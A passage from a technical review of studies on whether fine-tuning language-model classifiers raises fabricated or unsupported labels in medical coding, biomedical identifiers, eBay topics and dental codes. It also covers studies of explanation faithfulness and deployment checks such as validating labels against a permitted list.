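| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.21% | 0.00% | 43.35% | 0.73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.64% | 0.00% | 8.98% | 7.34% |
| Mistral NeMo | 3.17% | 0.08% | 3.12% | 1.04% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96% | 0.00% | 0.80% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.49% | 0.01% | 22.18% | 0.42% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.53% | 0.06% | 8.87% | 0.07% |
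| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57% | 0.04% | 0.51% | 0.11% |

Accuracy rose at the same time. Among valid answers, the share with exactly the right ICD-10 code rose from 1–24% to 41–58%, depending on the model. Showing the original models five worked examples in the prompt raised that share by at most 4.3 percentage points, so the gain from fine-tuning probably reflects knowledge of the codes more than practice with the format.

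The figures for invalid answers have two weaknesses. First, the program cut off every answer after 20 tokens, so a long answer could be cut off before it reached the code. Lenz and colleagues reduced this problem by asking the original models to answer briefly, but some answers may still have been counted as invalid only because they were too long, which would inflate the rates before training. Second, the program checked only whether an answer had the form of a code. A code such as C99.9, which has the right form but does not exist, could pass this check, so the figures could miss invented codes both before and after training.

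Qwen3 8B is the exception in the table, since 7.34% of its ICD-O answers were still invalid after training. Across the models, most invalid ICD-O answers were either morphology codes, which describe the tumour's tissue and not its location, or invented mixtures of morphology and topography codes. The composition argument predicts such mixtures. The training data also contained 163,200 questions asking for an ICD-10 code, 28,040 about morphology and only 13,380 asking for an ICD-O topography code. Lenz and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best ICD-10 accuracy, without considering invalid ICD-O codes.

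### Wrong codes that look valid

Lenz and colleagues calculated accuracy among valid answers only. The next table converts their ICD-O results for four models into shares of all answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong but well formed | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 8.4% | 48.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 27.3% | 72.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, before | 15.8% | 62.0% | 22.2% |
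| Qwen3 32B, after | 25.9% | 73.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 4.2% | 77.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 21.9% | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 21.2% | 78.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after | 39.6% | 60.3% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B became more than three times as accurate, and its well-formed wrong codes rose by half. These codes also rose in Qwen3 32B and, slightly, in Mixtral 8x7B. They fell in the other five models, though hardly at all in Qwen2.5 7B. On ICD-10, they fell in all eight models.

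If every invalid answer counts as fabricated, none of the models got worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong or invalid ICD-O answer 91.6% of the time before training and 72.7% afterwards. But in a hospital, a program can reject an answer it cannot read and pass the case to a person, while a well-formed wrong code goes into the patient's record. Lenz and colleagues give this as a reason for reporting invalid answers and wrong codes separately. With such a program, unreadable answers count as withheld in the counting identity. Training then raises coverage from 57% to 99%, and the number of wrong codes that reach the record from about 482 to 720 per 1,000 answers.

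Some of these errors were unavoidable because the descriptions did not contain enough information. Two reviewers, helped by a specialist on the hard cases, examined 100 descriptions and concluded that 30 did not determine the full ICD-10 code and 35 did not determine the full ICD-O code. For example, one description mentioned only a tumour of the right kidney, which could be C64 if malignant, D30.0 if benign or D41.0 if its behaviour is uncertain. The correct response in such cases is to leave the code open, but every answer in the training data was a code or a yes or no. After training, all eight models gave a well-formed ICD-10 code more than 99.9% of the time.

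When a description determined only the first three characters of the ICD-10 code, the fine-tuned models got those characters right in at least 92% of cases. They then added a digit that the description did not support.

### More codes per note, right and wrong

A tumour description takes one code of each kind, while a discharge summary, which a hospital writes when a patient leaves, may need a dozen or more. A model can omit many of a summary's codes without refusing to answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tested two small Qwen models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two collections of American hospital records. They compared several prompts with LoRA fine-tuning on summaries and their correct codes.

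Their results give precision and recall, from which the number of wrong codes follows. If recall is R and precision is P, then for every 100 codes in the reference the model assigns 100R/P codes, of which 100R are right. The wrong ones number

wrong codes per 100 = 100R × (1 − P)/P

For Qwen3 4B on the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes, the results are:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Micro-F1 | Wrong codes per 100 in the reference |
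|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 11.0% | 52.8% | 18.2 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 75.2% | 70.1% | 72.6 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 75.6% | 73.6 | 23 |
| PLM-ICD, a model with a classification head | 68.1% | 68.0% | 68.1 | 32 |

Fine-tuning quadrupled the F1 score and tripled the number of wrong codes. Both also rose when the test covered all the codes in MIMIC-III instead of only the common ones, with wrong codes going from 11 to 32 per 100 and F1 from 5.7 to 45.8. This is the clearest case in the medical coding studies of accuracy and unsupported labels rising together, and it compares the same model before and after training on a real classification task.

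The original model made fewer errors because it assigned few codes. With the best prompt it listed about 21 codes for every 100 in the reference, and after fine-tuning it listed about 107. Precision also rose, so each code was more likely to be right. Had the original model listed as many codes, it would probably have made far more mistakes than the fine-tuned one did. These results fit the explanation that extra errors come from extra answers, and they show no sign of lost knowledge.

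These counts leave out invented codes, because the program that parsed the answers discarded invalid codes before scoring. Wang, Li and colleagues write that prompted models often produced invalid codes and that fine-tuning taught them the valid format. If so, invented codes may have become less common while unsupported ones tripled, and the total could have risen or fallen.

The reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for the F1 score of each list of codes. A wrong code lowers that score, and wrong codes fell from 32 to 23 per 100, though recall also fell by 3.5 points. When the task covered all the MIMIC-III codes, this stage raised recall from 39.3% to 51.4% and slightly reduced the number of wrong codes. But the reward ignored invalid codes. Adding an invented code to a list did not lower the reward, so the reward did not directly discourage inventing them.

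The classification head in the last row assigned as many wrong codes as the fine-tuned generative model and found fewer of the right ones. Models that don't generate their labels as text can therefore also assign unsupported codes.

### From code descriptions to hospital notes

In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o mini and three small Llama models on all 74,260 ICD-10 codes and their official descriptions. Exact matches on the descriptions rose from 3.35% to 97.48% for GPT-4o mini and from under 1% to almost 99% for the Llama models, the largest gains in this field. The study is also the best evidence that fine-tuning does not always make models fabricate more codes, since nonexistent codes became less common among the models' errors. In some cases the models more often chose a code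 at the wrong level of detail, because they now attempted specific codes instead of broad ones.

The test used the same descriptions as the training data, so a score of 97% mainly shows that the models had memorised the catalogue. When the researchers rearranged the words in the descriptions, the smallest Llama model scored 36% and the largest scored 78%. Scores on full discharge summaries were close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B matched 2.36% of the codes before training and 0.01% afterwards. Training on single descriptions, each followed by its code, gave the model no practice at finding diagnoses in a long document and seems to have removed what little ability it had.

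Further training fixed much of this. Hou and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model (1 billion weights) on reworded descriptions and 10,000 discharge summaries, then tested it on 2,211 other summaries, mostly from patients with circulatory diseases. The model's first code exactly matched the first code in the record in 1,530 cases (69.20%) and was in the right broad category in 87%. Almost every first code had been wrong before this training, so the number of wrong first codes fell by more than two thirds.

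A review of 535 wrong codes from 200 summaries showed what kind of errors remained:

| Problem | Share of wrong codes |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the summary supports the code | 42% |
| Some symptoms are present, but not enough for the diagnosis | 38% |
| The model broke a coding rule | 12% |
| The model misread the context | 8% |

Four fifths of these codes lacked adequate support in the text. One summary received a code for tobacco dependence although it never mentioned smoking. Tobacco dependence is a common diagnosis, and a model that defaults to common codes when the text offers little evidence would make this kind of mistake. In another summary, the model coded a past cervical cancer as current. The researchers did not review the original models' wrong codes in the same way, so the table describes the errors that remained after fine-tuning but does not show which ones fine-tuning added.

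A generated code can also be wrong by a single character. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model that gave M25.561, pain in the right knee, for a patient with pain in the left knee. The study's models also tended to assign plausible but unnecessary codes. Invented codes almost disappear when the prompt contains candidate codes, but *Large language models as medical code selectors* reports that models still chose a code for an unintelligible expression.

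### Gainers and losers

An accuracy score can stay the same while a model learns some labels and forgets others. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, avoided this problem by comparing each answer before and after fine-tuning. A "gainer" is a term that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right, and a "loser" is the reverse. The remaining terms are right both times or wrong both times. The change in the number of right answers is therefore

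right after − right before = gainers − losers

The task was to match biomedical terms with their identifiers. In the Gene Ontology (GO), a catalogue of what genes do and where in the cell they act, the nucleus is GO:0005634. In the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which lists abnormalities seen in patients, tremor is HP:0001337. Genes have both a number and a symbol, so tumor protein p53 is HGNC:11998 and TP53. For each catalogue, the researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on 600 terms, then tested it on those terms and on 600 others withheld from training. The counts for withheld terms below are calculated from the published percentages.

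| Task | Trained terms, before → after | Withheld terms right before | Gained | Lost | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO term to identifier | 1.0% → 43.7% | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| HPO term to identifier | 0.5% → 21.2% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gene name to number | 0.0% → 1.2% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% → 98.8% | 501 | 49 | 26 | 524 |
| Gene symbol to name | 45.8% → 96.0% | 293 | 148 | 22 | 419 |

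Accuracy rose by almost 43 points on the GO terms in the training data but did not improve on the withheld terms, where the model gained 1.2% and lost 1.3%. It knew the identifiers of ten withheld terms before fine-tuning and nine afterward, having lost eight of the original ten. Interference between similar facts would produce such losses, but eight terms are too few to establish the cause.

Results for gene symbols were different because the symbols carry meaning. TP53, for example, abbreviates the name of its gene, so a model that has learned how symbols relate to names can work out some symbols it has not seen. Pericharla and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's internal representations of terms and codes. Gene names resembled their own symbols more than other symbols, while terms with arbitrary identifiers did not match their codes in this way. Despite its gains on gene symbols,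 the model got 26 wrong that it had previously given correctly.

The model also learned identifiers more often when they were common in published articles. The GO identifiers it learned during training appeared in the biomedical literature 15 times on average, against about 3 times for those it still got wrong afterwards. For HPO identifiers, the averages were 2.5 and 0.6. Gene numbers are rare in articles, and the model learned hardly any of them in 20 passes through the data. Fine-tuning may therefore work best on codes the model has already partly learned, leaving rare codes most likely to be wrong.

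The study does not show whether the wrong identifiers were real or invented, because it counts only exact matches to the reference as right and does not look up the other answers in the catalogue. GO has 43,303 concepts, so a random seven-digit identifier would belong to a real concept about once in 230 attempts. A model that has learned which ranges of numbers are in use would do better, but many of its wrong answers could still be invented. In the tests by Born and colleagues, general models without special training often copied the form of SNOMED codes without their internal logic. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the others, and in most settings it was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes.

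The gainer and loser categories also do not account for abstention. If the original model says it does not know an identifier and the fine-tuned model makes one up, both answers are scored as wrong and the term counts as unchanged. For GO, 97.2% of the withheld terms were wrong both times, and this group would include any terms that shifted from abstention to fabrication. Researchers could extend the method by assigning each answer one of the four states in the counting identity and recording every change between states.

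### Invented topics at eBay

Topic labels are made of ordinary words, so a model can usually infer their meaning without having memorised them. Kasliwal and Singh fine-tuned three generative classifiers of different sizes in the same way and tested them on 39,172 messages from eBay conversations.

| Model size | Macro-F1 | Messages with an invented label | Distinct invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|
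| 1 billion weights | 0.4501 | 42 (0.11%) | 22 |
| 4 billion weights | 0.4908 | 54 (0.14%) | 17 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.5404 | 100 (0.26%) | 29 |

Accuracy and the number of invented labels rise together from one row of the table to the next. But each row is a different model, and none has a count of invented labels from before fine-tuning. The table shows that a more accurate classifier can invent more labels than a less accurate one, but not how fine-tuning changed either model.

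The trend is uneven. The difference between 42 and 54 messages could easily be chance, and the middle model invented the fewest distinct labels. Only the largest model clearly differs from the other two. The gain in macro-F1 also depends on which topics the average includes. When Kasliwal and Singh include every topic with at least one training example, the three scores are 0.436, 0.457 and 0.473, so the largest model leads the smallest by less than four points rather than nine.

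All three models most often invented labels about shipping. "Shipping-issue" was among the most common for each model, as were "shipping-insurance" for the smallest, "shipping-complaint" for the middle one and "shipping-label" for the largest. "Return-issue" was also frequent. These combinations fit the composition argument, but they fit its prediction about rare labels less well, since shipping and returns are common subjects. However, a common subject gives the model more opportunities to make a mistake and may also have many similar labels.

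The researchers also trained DeBERTa, a smaller model with a classification head. It scored 0.4062 on conversations, below all three generative models. On product reviews, a simpler task, it scored 0.7047, between the smallest generative model (0.6502) and the largest (0.8031). Using the largest generative model instead of DeBERTa for conversations raised macro-F1 by 13 points but introduced invented labels for about one message in 390. Because that model's macro-F1 was only 0.54, unsupported topics from the permitted list are almost certainly a much bigger problem than invented ones.

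eBay's system for conversations handles about 250 requests a second. If that rate held all day, a 0.26% rate of invented labels would produce about 55,000 of them a day. In production, eBay therefore uses a program that either replaces a common invented label with the permitted topic closest to it in meaning or discards it.

Discarding an invalid label means it is counted as withheld instead. Replacing it produces a valid label, but that label may be wrong. For example, if the program replaces "shipping-issue" with a permitted topic about late delivery when the buyer was complaining about a crushed box, the new label is unsupported, and the error is harder to spot than the original invalid label. Kasliwal and Singh do not report how often the replacements were right.

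### Extra codes in dental records

*AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* (Annareddy, Noori and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest examples of fine-tuned classifiers inventing codes, but the study is too flawed to show why it happened. The models had to read a dentist's note and list the codes for the procedures performed. The dataset used only ten codes, all from the American dental catalogue, in which every code begins with D. For a tooth extraction, one fine-tuned model listed "K0409" alongside the correct code, and another added "T1234" for the same visit. "P0310" appeared for a root canal.

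The researchers tested GPT-4o mini with a prompt and a few examples. They also tested two small fine-tuned language models and a recurrent network, an older kind of model that reads text word by word. The recurrent network had one output for each of the ten codes. In the table, the first two columns of scores are published, and the last two are calculated from published figures.

| Model | Distinct labels | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 on the ten real codes | Mistakes per note |
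|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 22 | 0.961 | 0.454 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| TinyLlama, fine-tuned in compressed form | 42 | 0.783 | 0.217 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Phi-1.5, fine-tuned | 27 | 0.914 | 0.361 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Recurrent network | 10 | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.94 | 0.19 |

The language models' low macro-F1 scores in Annareddy and colleagues' study seem to result from averaging in labels outside the ten real codes, although the paper attributes the scores to difficulty with rare procedures. Macro-recall was 0.4545 for GPT-4o mini, 0.2381 for TinyLlama and 0.3704 for Phi-1.5, in each case exactly ten divided by the number of distinct labels. The models found every instance of the ten real codes, and the scoring program then averaged in a zero for each extra label. With only the ten real codes in the average, two of the three language models score higher than the recurrent network.

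The extra labels are still errors. TinyLlama made about four times as many mistakes per note as the recurrent network, and only 39% of its notes had exactly the right set of codes. The recurrent network mainly left codes out instead of adding them. GPT-4o mini's few errors were almost all labels from outside the list, often identifiers from SNODENT, a catalogue of dental diagnoses. Some of the fine-tuned models' extra labels may also be real dental codes for procedures that the dataset did not include.

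The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning has little value, because the study used three different language models and has no results for TinyLlama or Phi-1.5 before fine-tuning. The study also describes the models inconsistently. One passage says that both fine-tuned versions started from TinyLlama to isolate the effect of compression, while others say that one started from Phi-1.5. The researchers blame compression for TinyLlama's worse results, but the difference between the models could explain them just as well.

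Another problem is that a program assembled the notes from templates, and the sample notes in the error analysis list the codes explicitly, as in "Procedures: CDT-D7140 Extraction". A model can get such a note right by copying the codes, which would explain why all three language models found every real code. GPT-4o mini may have copied its diagnostic identifiers too, since the same one, SND-PER-010, appears in two of the sample errors. The recurrent network received only 100 tokens of each note, while the fine-tuned models received 256, so it may have missed codes that were included in their input.

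Copying could explain "K0409" or "T1234" only if those strings also appeared in the notes. To find out whether fine-tuning caused these outputs, the researchers would have to remove the codes from the notes and run TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on the edited notes before and after training.

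## Studies of the explanations and evidence that accompany a label

Many classifiers write a reason next to the label so that a person can check the decision. Accuracy takes no account of that reason, and often the training doesn't either. For a model that writes a label and then an explanation, the full training loss on one example would be

loss = −log p(label | text) − log p(explanation | text, label)

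If the training examples contain only labels, the explanation term is missing, so training gives the model no direct signal about its explanations. Training can still change them, because the same weights produce both labels and explanations. In the CLSGen experiment described earlier, an extreme case, training only on classification eventually left the model barely able to write.

Few researchers have compared one classifier's explanations before and after fine-tuning. The closest evidence is about whether explanations reflect how the model reaches its answers. Evidence about invented content comes mostly from tasks other than classification.

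### Two ways to be wrong

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, use the example "I hate waking up early", which a model labels as negative. If the model explains that the writer missed a train, anyone can see from the text that the explanation is false. If it explains that the word "hate" decided the label, it is right about the text but may still misreport how it reached the answer, since it might have answered "negative" without that word. Only an experiment on the model can show whether the word affected the label.

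Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what determined the model's answer. A faithful explanation can still be false about the input. For example, a model might misread "not bad" as a complaint, label the review negative for that reason, and explain the label by saying that the review contains a complaint.

### Training a model to explain financial claims

Developers can supply the missing explanation term by training on examples that include explanations. Purbey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *1-800-SHARED-TASKS at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, where the model received a financial claim with a background passage and had to label the claim as true, false or lacking enough information. They trained several open models on 1,500 claims, chose the best using a development set of 453 others, and tested it on 1,304 more.

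The best model, Qwen2.5 7B, learned with LoRA in two stages. It made three passes through the data with labels only, then five with labels and explanations. Purbey and colleagues compared this with training on both from the start:

| Training | Micro-F1, development | ROUGE-1, development | Micro-F1, test | ROUGE-1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, 3 passes | 0.846 | – | – | – |
| Labels and explanations, 5 passes | 0.832 | 0.671 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
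| Labels and explanations, 8 passes | 0.823 | 0.687 | – | – |
| Labels for 3 passes, then both for 5 | 0.837 | 0.717 | 0.828 | 0.725 |

Learning to explain reduced accuracy only slightly, with the two-stage method labeling about four fewer of the 453 claims correctly than training on labels only. The two-stage method also produced explanations closer to the reference explanations, though part of its nine-point lead on the test set may come from three extra training passes. With equal training, it led by three points on the development set.

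ROUGE-1 measures how many words an explanation shares with a reference:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the output + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Profit at the firm rose by 12 percent in 2023", and the model writes "fell" instead of "rose". Nine of the ten words match, so this false explanation scores 0.90. A rough but true paraphrase, "Annual earnings went up about an eighth", scores zero. Related measures have the same problem. The false sentence scores 0.78 on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and 0.90 on ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Both scores are higher than the trained model's 0.68 and 0.69.

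Purbey and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE may not measure whether an explanation is correct. The high ROUGE-2 score suggests that the model reproduced long runs of the reference text, perhaps by copying from the background passage. Copying would make fabrication less likely, but a copied sentence can still be irrelevant to the label. The study has no scores for Qwen before fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether training made false explanations more or less common.

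As in the format that Alderete and colleagues tested, the label comes first, so the explanation cannot affect it.

### Do the stated words decide the label?

Doi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to directly testing how label-only training affects a classifier's explanations. They used two chat models, Tulu 2 7B and 13B, and three tasks: classifying the sentiment of social media posts, classifying the topic of news items, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned copies of the models with LoRA on about 50,000 correctly labelled examples per task, mixed with some of the models' original training data to preserve their ability to follow instructions.

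Each model classified a text and named the one word that mattered most. The researchers then blanked out that word and asked for the label again. They counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed.

| Model and task | Accuracy, before → after | Faithful explanations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 73.7% → 89.6% | 12.0% → 12.6% |
| 7B, sentence pairs | 76.0% → 91.1% | 19.9% → 16.1% |
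| 7B, news topics | 75.0% → 90.4% | 24.8% → 12.7% |
| 13B, sentiment | 71.2% → 90.1% | 14.0% → 14.1% |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 81.4% → 91.8% | 17.7% → 18.2% |
| 13B, news topics | 81.5% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 9.9% |

They repeated the test with two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model rewrote the text with the important word blanked out, and in the other it changed a word to reverse the label. Accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons, while faithfulness fell in 12. In the six comparisons on news topics, faithfulness always fell, by roughly half.

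This result compares classifiers before and after, but part of the fall in the score may not mean that the explanations got worse. The score could fall because removing one word changed the label less often, even if the classifier was just as good at naming the most important word. For example, one of the news items is "Next space station crew to launch". A good topic classifier can use "space", "station", "crew" and "launch", so removing any one of them should leave the label unchanged. A weaker classifier may depend on a single word, or be so unsure that any edit changes the label.

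One way to check an explanation is to compare the word the model named with the most influential word, which is found by removing each word in turn. Doi and colleagues made this comparison for the original models on 1,000 sentiment examples. Removing the most influential word changed the label 34% of the time for the 7B model and 30% for the 13B. Removing the word the model had named changed it 12% and 13% of the time, respectively. So the explanations were poor even before fine-tuning. Without the same comparison for the fine-tuned models, it is unclear how much worse the explanations became.

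The scores also leave out invented evidence, because Doi and colleagues excluded any answer that named a word absent from the text, treating it as a failure to follow instructions. Their result is therefore about misreported reasons and does not show whether label-only training makes models invent more details.

Training models on the most influential words made most explanations more faithful. On sentiment, the 13B model's score for naming the important word rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy, but in its figures for news topics, accuracy fell from 75% to 53% for the 7B model and from 82% to 60% for the 13B. A less accurate classifier may also change its label more easily, which would inflate the faithfulness score.

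### Written reasoning after fine-tuning

Some models write their reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning can affect the label, but it may not. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in medicine and common sense, using the correct answers without reasoning. They then asked the models to reason step by step, and cut the reasoning short, replaced later steps with dots, or reworded them. If a model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, the missing half probably did not affect the answer.

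After fine-tuning, Llama more often gave the same answer when its reasoning was cut short or replaced by dots, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. The result for Llama is unsurprising, since training on bare answers gives a model practice in answering without reasoning steps.

A single example from the paper shows why less faithful reasoning is not necessarily more fabricated. An exam question described a man with a painful eye and mentioned a photograph, which Llama, a text-only model, could not see. Before fine-tuning, the model invented evidence by writing that the photograph showed a "characteristic dendritic ulcer". It then argued for herpes simplex but chose herpes zoster. After fine-tuning, it repeated for step after step that the patient had pain and blurry vision, which was true but useless.

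More recent results suggest that the effect depends on whether the task requires written steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested models on a puzzle in which four letters move between four boxes through a series of swaps, and the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the rest of the answer followed from the error. For Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights, the rest of the answer followed from the error more than 90% of the time. On problems that the model had tracked correctly up to the edit, the rates before and after post-training (the general training that turns a base model into an assistant) differed by less than three percentage points.

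However, with four or more swaps, these models did no better than chance unless they wrote out the steps. Sentiment and topic classification are more like Lobo and colleagues' questions, because a model can usually answer without writing steps. General post-training also differs from fine-tuning on one task's labels. Xin's results therefore count against the idea that training always weakens reasoning, but they provide little reassurance about a classifier trained on labels alone.

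Yes-or-no questions are closer to two-label classification. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, used such questions in one of their tests. They replaced a reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how much less likely its original answer became. If p is the answer's probability with the original reasoning and p′ its probability with the altered reasoning, the score is

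log p − log p′

A Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on answers alone had an average score of 0.07, which corresponds to making the answer about 7% less likely, so the stated reasons hardly mattered. Another copy, trained on reasoning in which such replacements had disrupted the answer, scored 0.72, equivalent to halving the answer's probability. It was also more accurate on these questions, at 84% compared with 77%.

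The improvement sometimes came with lower accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy was 41% instead of 50%, and the published error ranges do not overlap, although Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that training for faithful reasoning lowered accuracy by about 20% on questions about common misconceptions. *LIFT* has no scores for the models before any fine-tuning, so it cannot show that answer-only training caused the weak link between reasons and answers.

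*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds conflicting results across this literature and attributes some of the conflict to differences in models and tests. Explanations with low faithfulness scores can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models used a model's explanations to predict how it would behave. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

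### False details in the prompt

False evidence can also enter through the prompt. Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, asked six chat models to label film and business reviews as positive or negative and then explain the label. In some prompts, they added invented details that supported the wrong label and asked whether the model could conclude that that label was correct.

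With one false detail in the prompt, Llama 2 13B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.7% to 38.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was following the prompt more than the review. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 87.3%. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on business reviews fell from 97% to 75% with one false detail, 66% with two and 57% with three.

The researchers changed the prompt but not the models' weights, so fine-tuning did not cause these drops. A developer who sees similar errors in a fine-tuned classifier should therefore check the prompt for false claims, for example in a summary written by another program.

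Shangguan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the truth of Llama 2 13B's responses. Responses with correct labels received nearly perfect scores, higher than those with wrong labels. Correct labels therefore rarely came with false reasons in this test, perhaps because the evidence for a review's sentiment is usually easy to find in its text. The same may not hold for a diagnosis code that depends on one line in a long note.

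### Free text from models tuned to a subject

Studies of longer answers give some idea of what models invent when they are not given the evidence. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. On test questions that closely resembled the training ones, about 82% of the answers were correct. This includes the 38% of all answers that were correct but contained extra details.

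Porwal and colleagues define those extra details as relevant information that the answer did not need. They did not check separately whether each one was true, so the details were not necessarily hallucinations. The model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. The original chat model may have been just as wordy, but they did not score it on these questions.

Some answers were plainly false. When asked whether Lamini could process audio and video, the model answered that it could do so effectively, but according to the reference answer, Lamini was not designed for direct video processing.

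The researchers also tested 39 names of functions and settings from the library. The model adequately described 20 of the 23 whose names reveal their purpose, such as "add_data", but only 3 of the 16 with less informative names. When given descriptions of those three functions, the model could not name any of them. This "0% retrieval" is a weak statistic because it rests on three cases. The gap between 20 of 23 and 3 of 16 is better evidence that the model was often guessing from the name. A classifier explaining an unfamiliar label may do the same, although Porwal and colleagues did not test one.

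*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models tuned on scientific text with the general models they came from, a before-and-after comparison that the Lamini study lacks. Each model wrote a paragraph from memory on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, then listed references to support it. The support score in the table measures how many of the paragraph's claims are backed up by a survey article or reference work, with a penalty for short answers. The citation score depends on whether the cited works exist.

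| General model → scientific version | Support score | Citation score | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
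| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM1.5 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 7.7 → 5.7 |

The citation score fell in all seven pairs and the support score fell clearly in five. That looks like strong evidence that tuning on scientific text increases fabrication, but both measures have problems. The citation score combines the share of citations that are real with a target of five real ones per answer. If v of n citations are real, then

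P = v/n, R = the smaller of v/5 and 1, score = 2PR/(P + R)

A model that gives two real references and no invented ones scores 0.57, which is lower than the 0.67 for a model that gives five real and five invented ones. All seven scientific versions gave fewer citations than the general models, and SciTulu 7B gave hardly any, so their scores could fall even if they invented fewer references.

The support score is even less reliable. When people judged a sample of the claims, it matched their judgments only 61% of the time, barely better than chance given the mix of answers. A more reliable measure, which checks claims against web search results, covered only three of the pairs. It fell in two, though only slightly in one of them, and rose in the third.

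Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that the scientific models were internally less confident but used more assertive language. The difference in language is tiny, with medians of 4.87 and 4.84 on a six-point scale. Only two of the seven pairs, those with SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B, clearly show both lower confidence and more assertive language. The models' developers used different data and training methods, so we cannot tell from the comparison which part of the tuning caused any of these differences.

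A classifier usually has the relevant text in its input and can quote from it, whereas these models had to recall facts and references. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a fine-tuned classifier would invent a symptom when labeling a patient's note. They are more relevant if the classifier has to support its label with something outside the input, such as a coding guideline or a published study.

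## Tests of preventive measures for deployment

After fine-tuning, a developer can still reduce fabrication by restricting the classifier's output, listing candidate labels in its prompt, or letting it withhold a label when its confidence is low. These measures don't change the model's weights, so they can be combined with changes to training such as self-distillation, attention-only training and refusal-aware training. Most of them address only one kind of fabrication, and some turn one kind into another.

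### Blocking invalid labels

A classification head cannot produce an invalid label, but it can still assign a valid label that the input does not support. Using one does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In *GenCLS++*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B to write labels as text and compared it with classification heads on four public datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning, the heads were more accurate on three of the four, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. After reinforcement learning and a search for better prompts, the generative classifier was more accurate on all four, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. The results for the heads came from earlier studies, so other differences between the systems may explain part of these gaps.

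A generative classifier can keep its text output if a program checks each finished label against the permitted list, which catches every invalid label. The system can then pass the case to a person or, as eBay's repair step does, substitute a permitted label, though that label may be unsupported.

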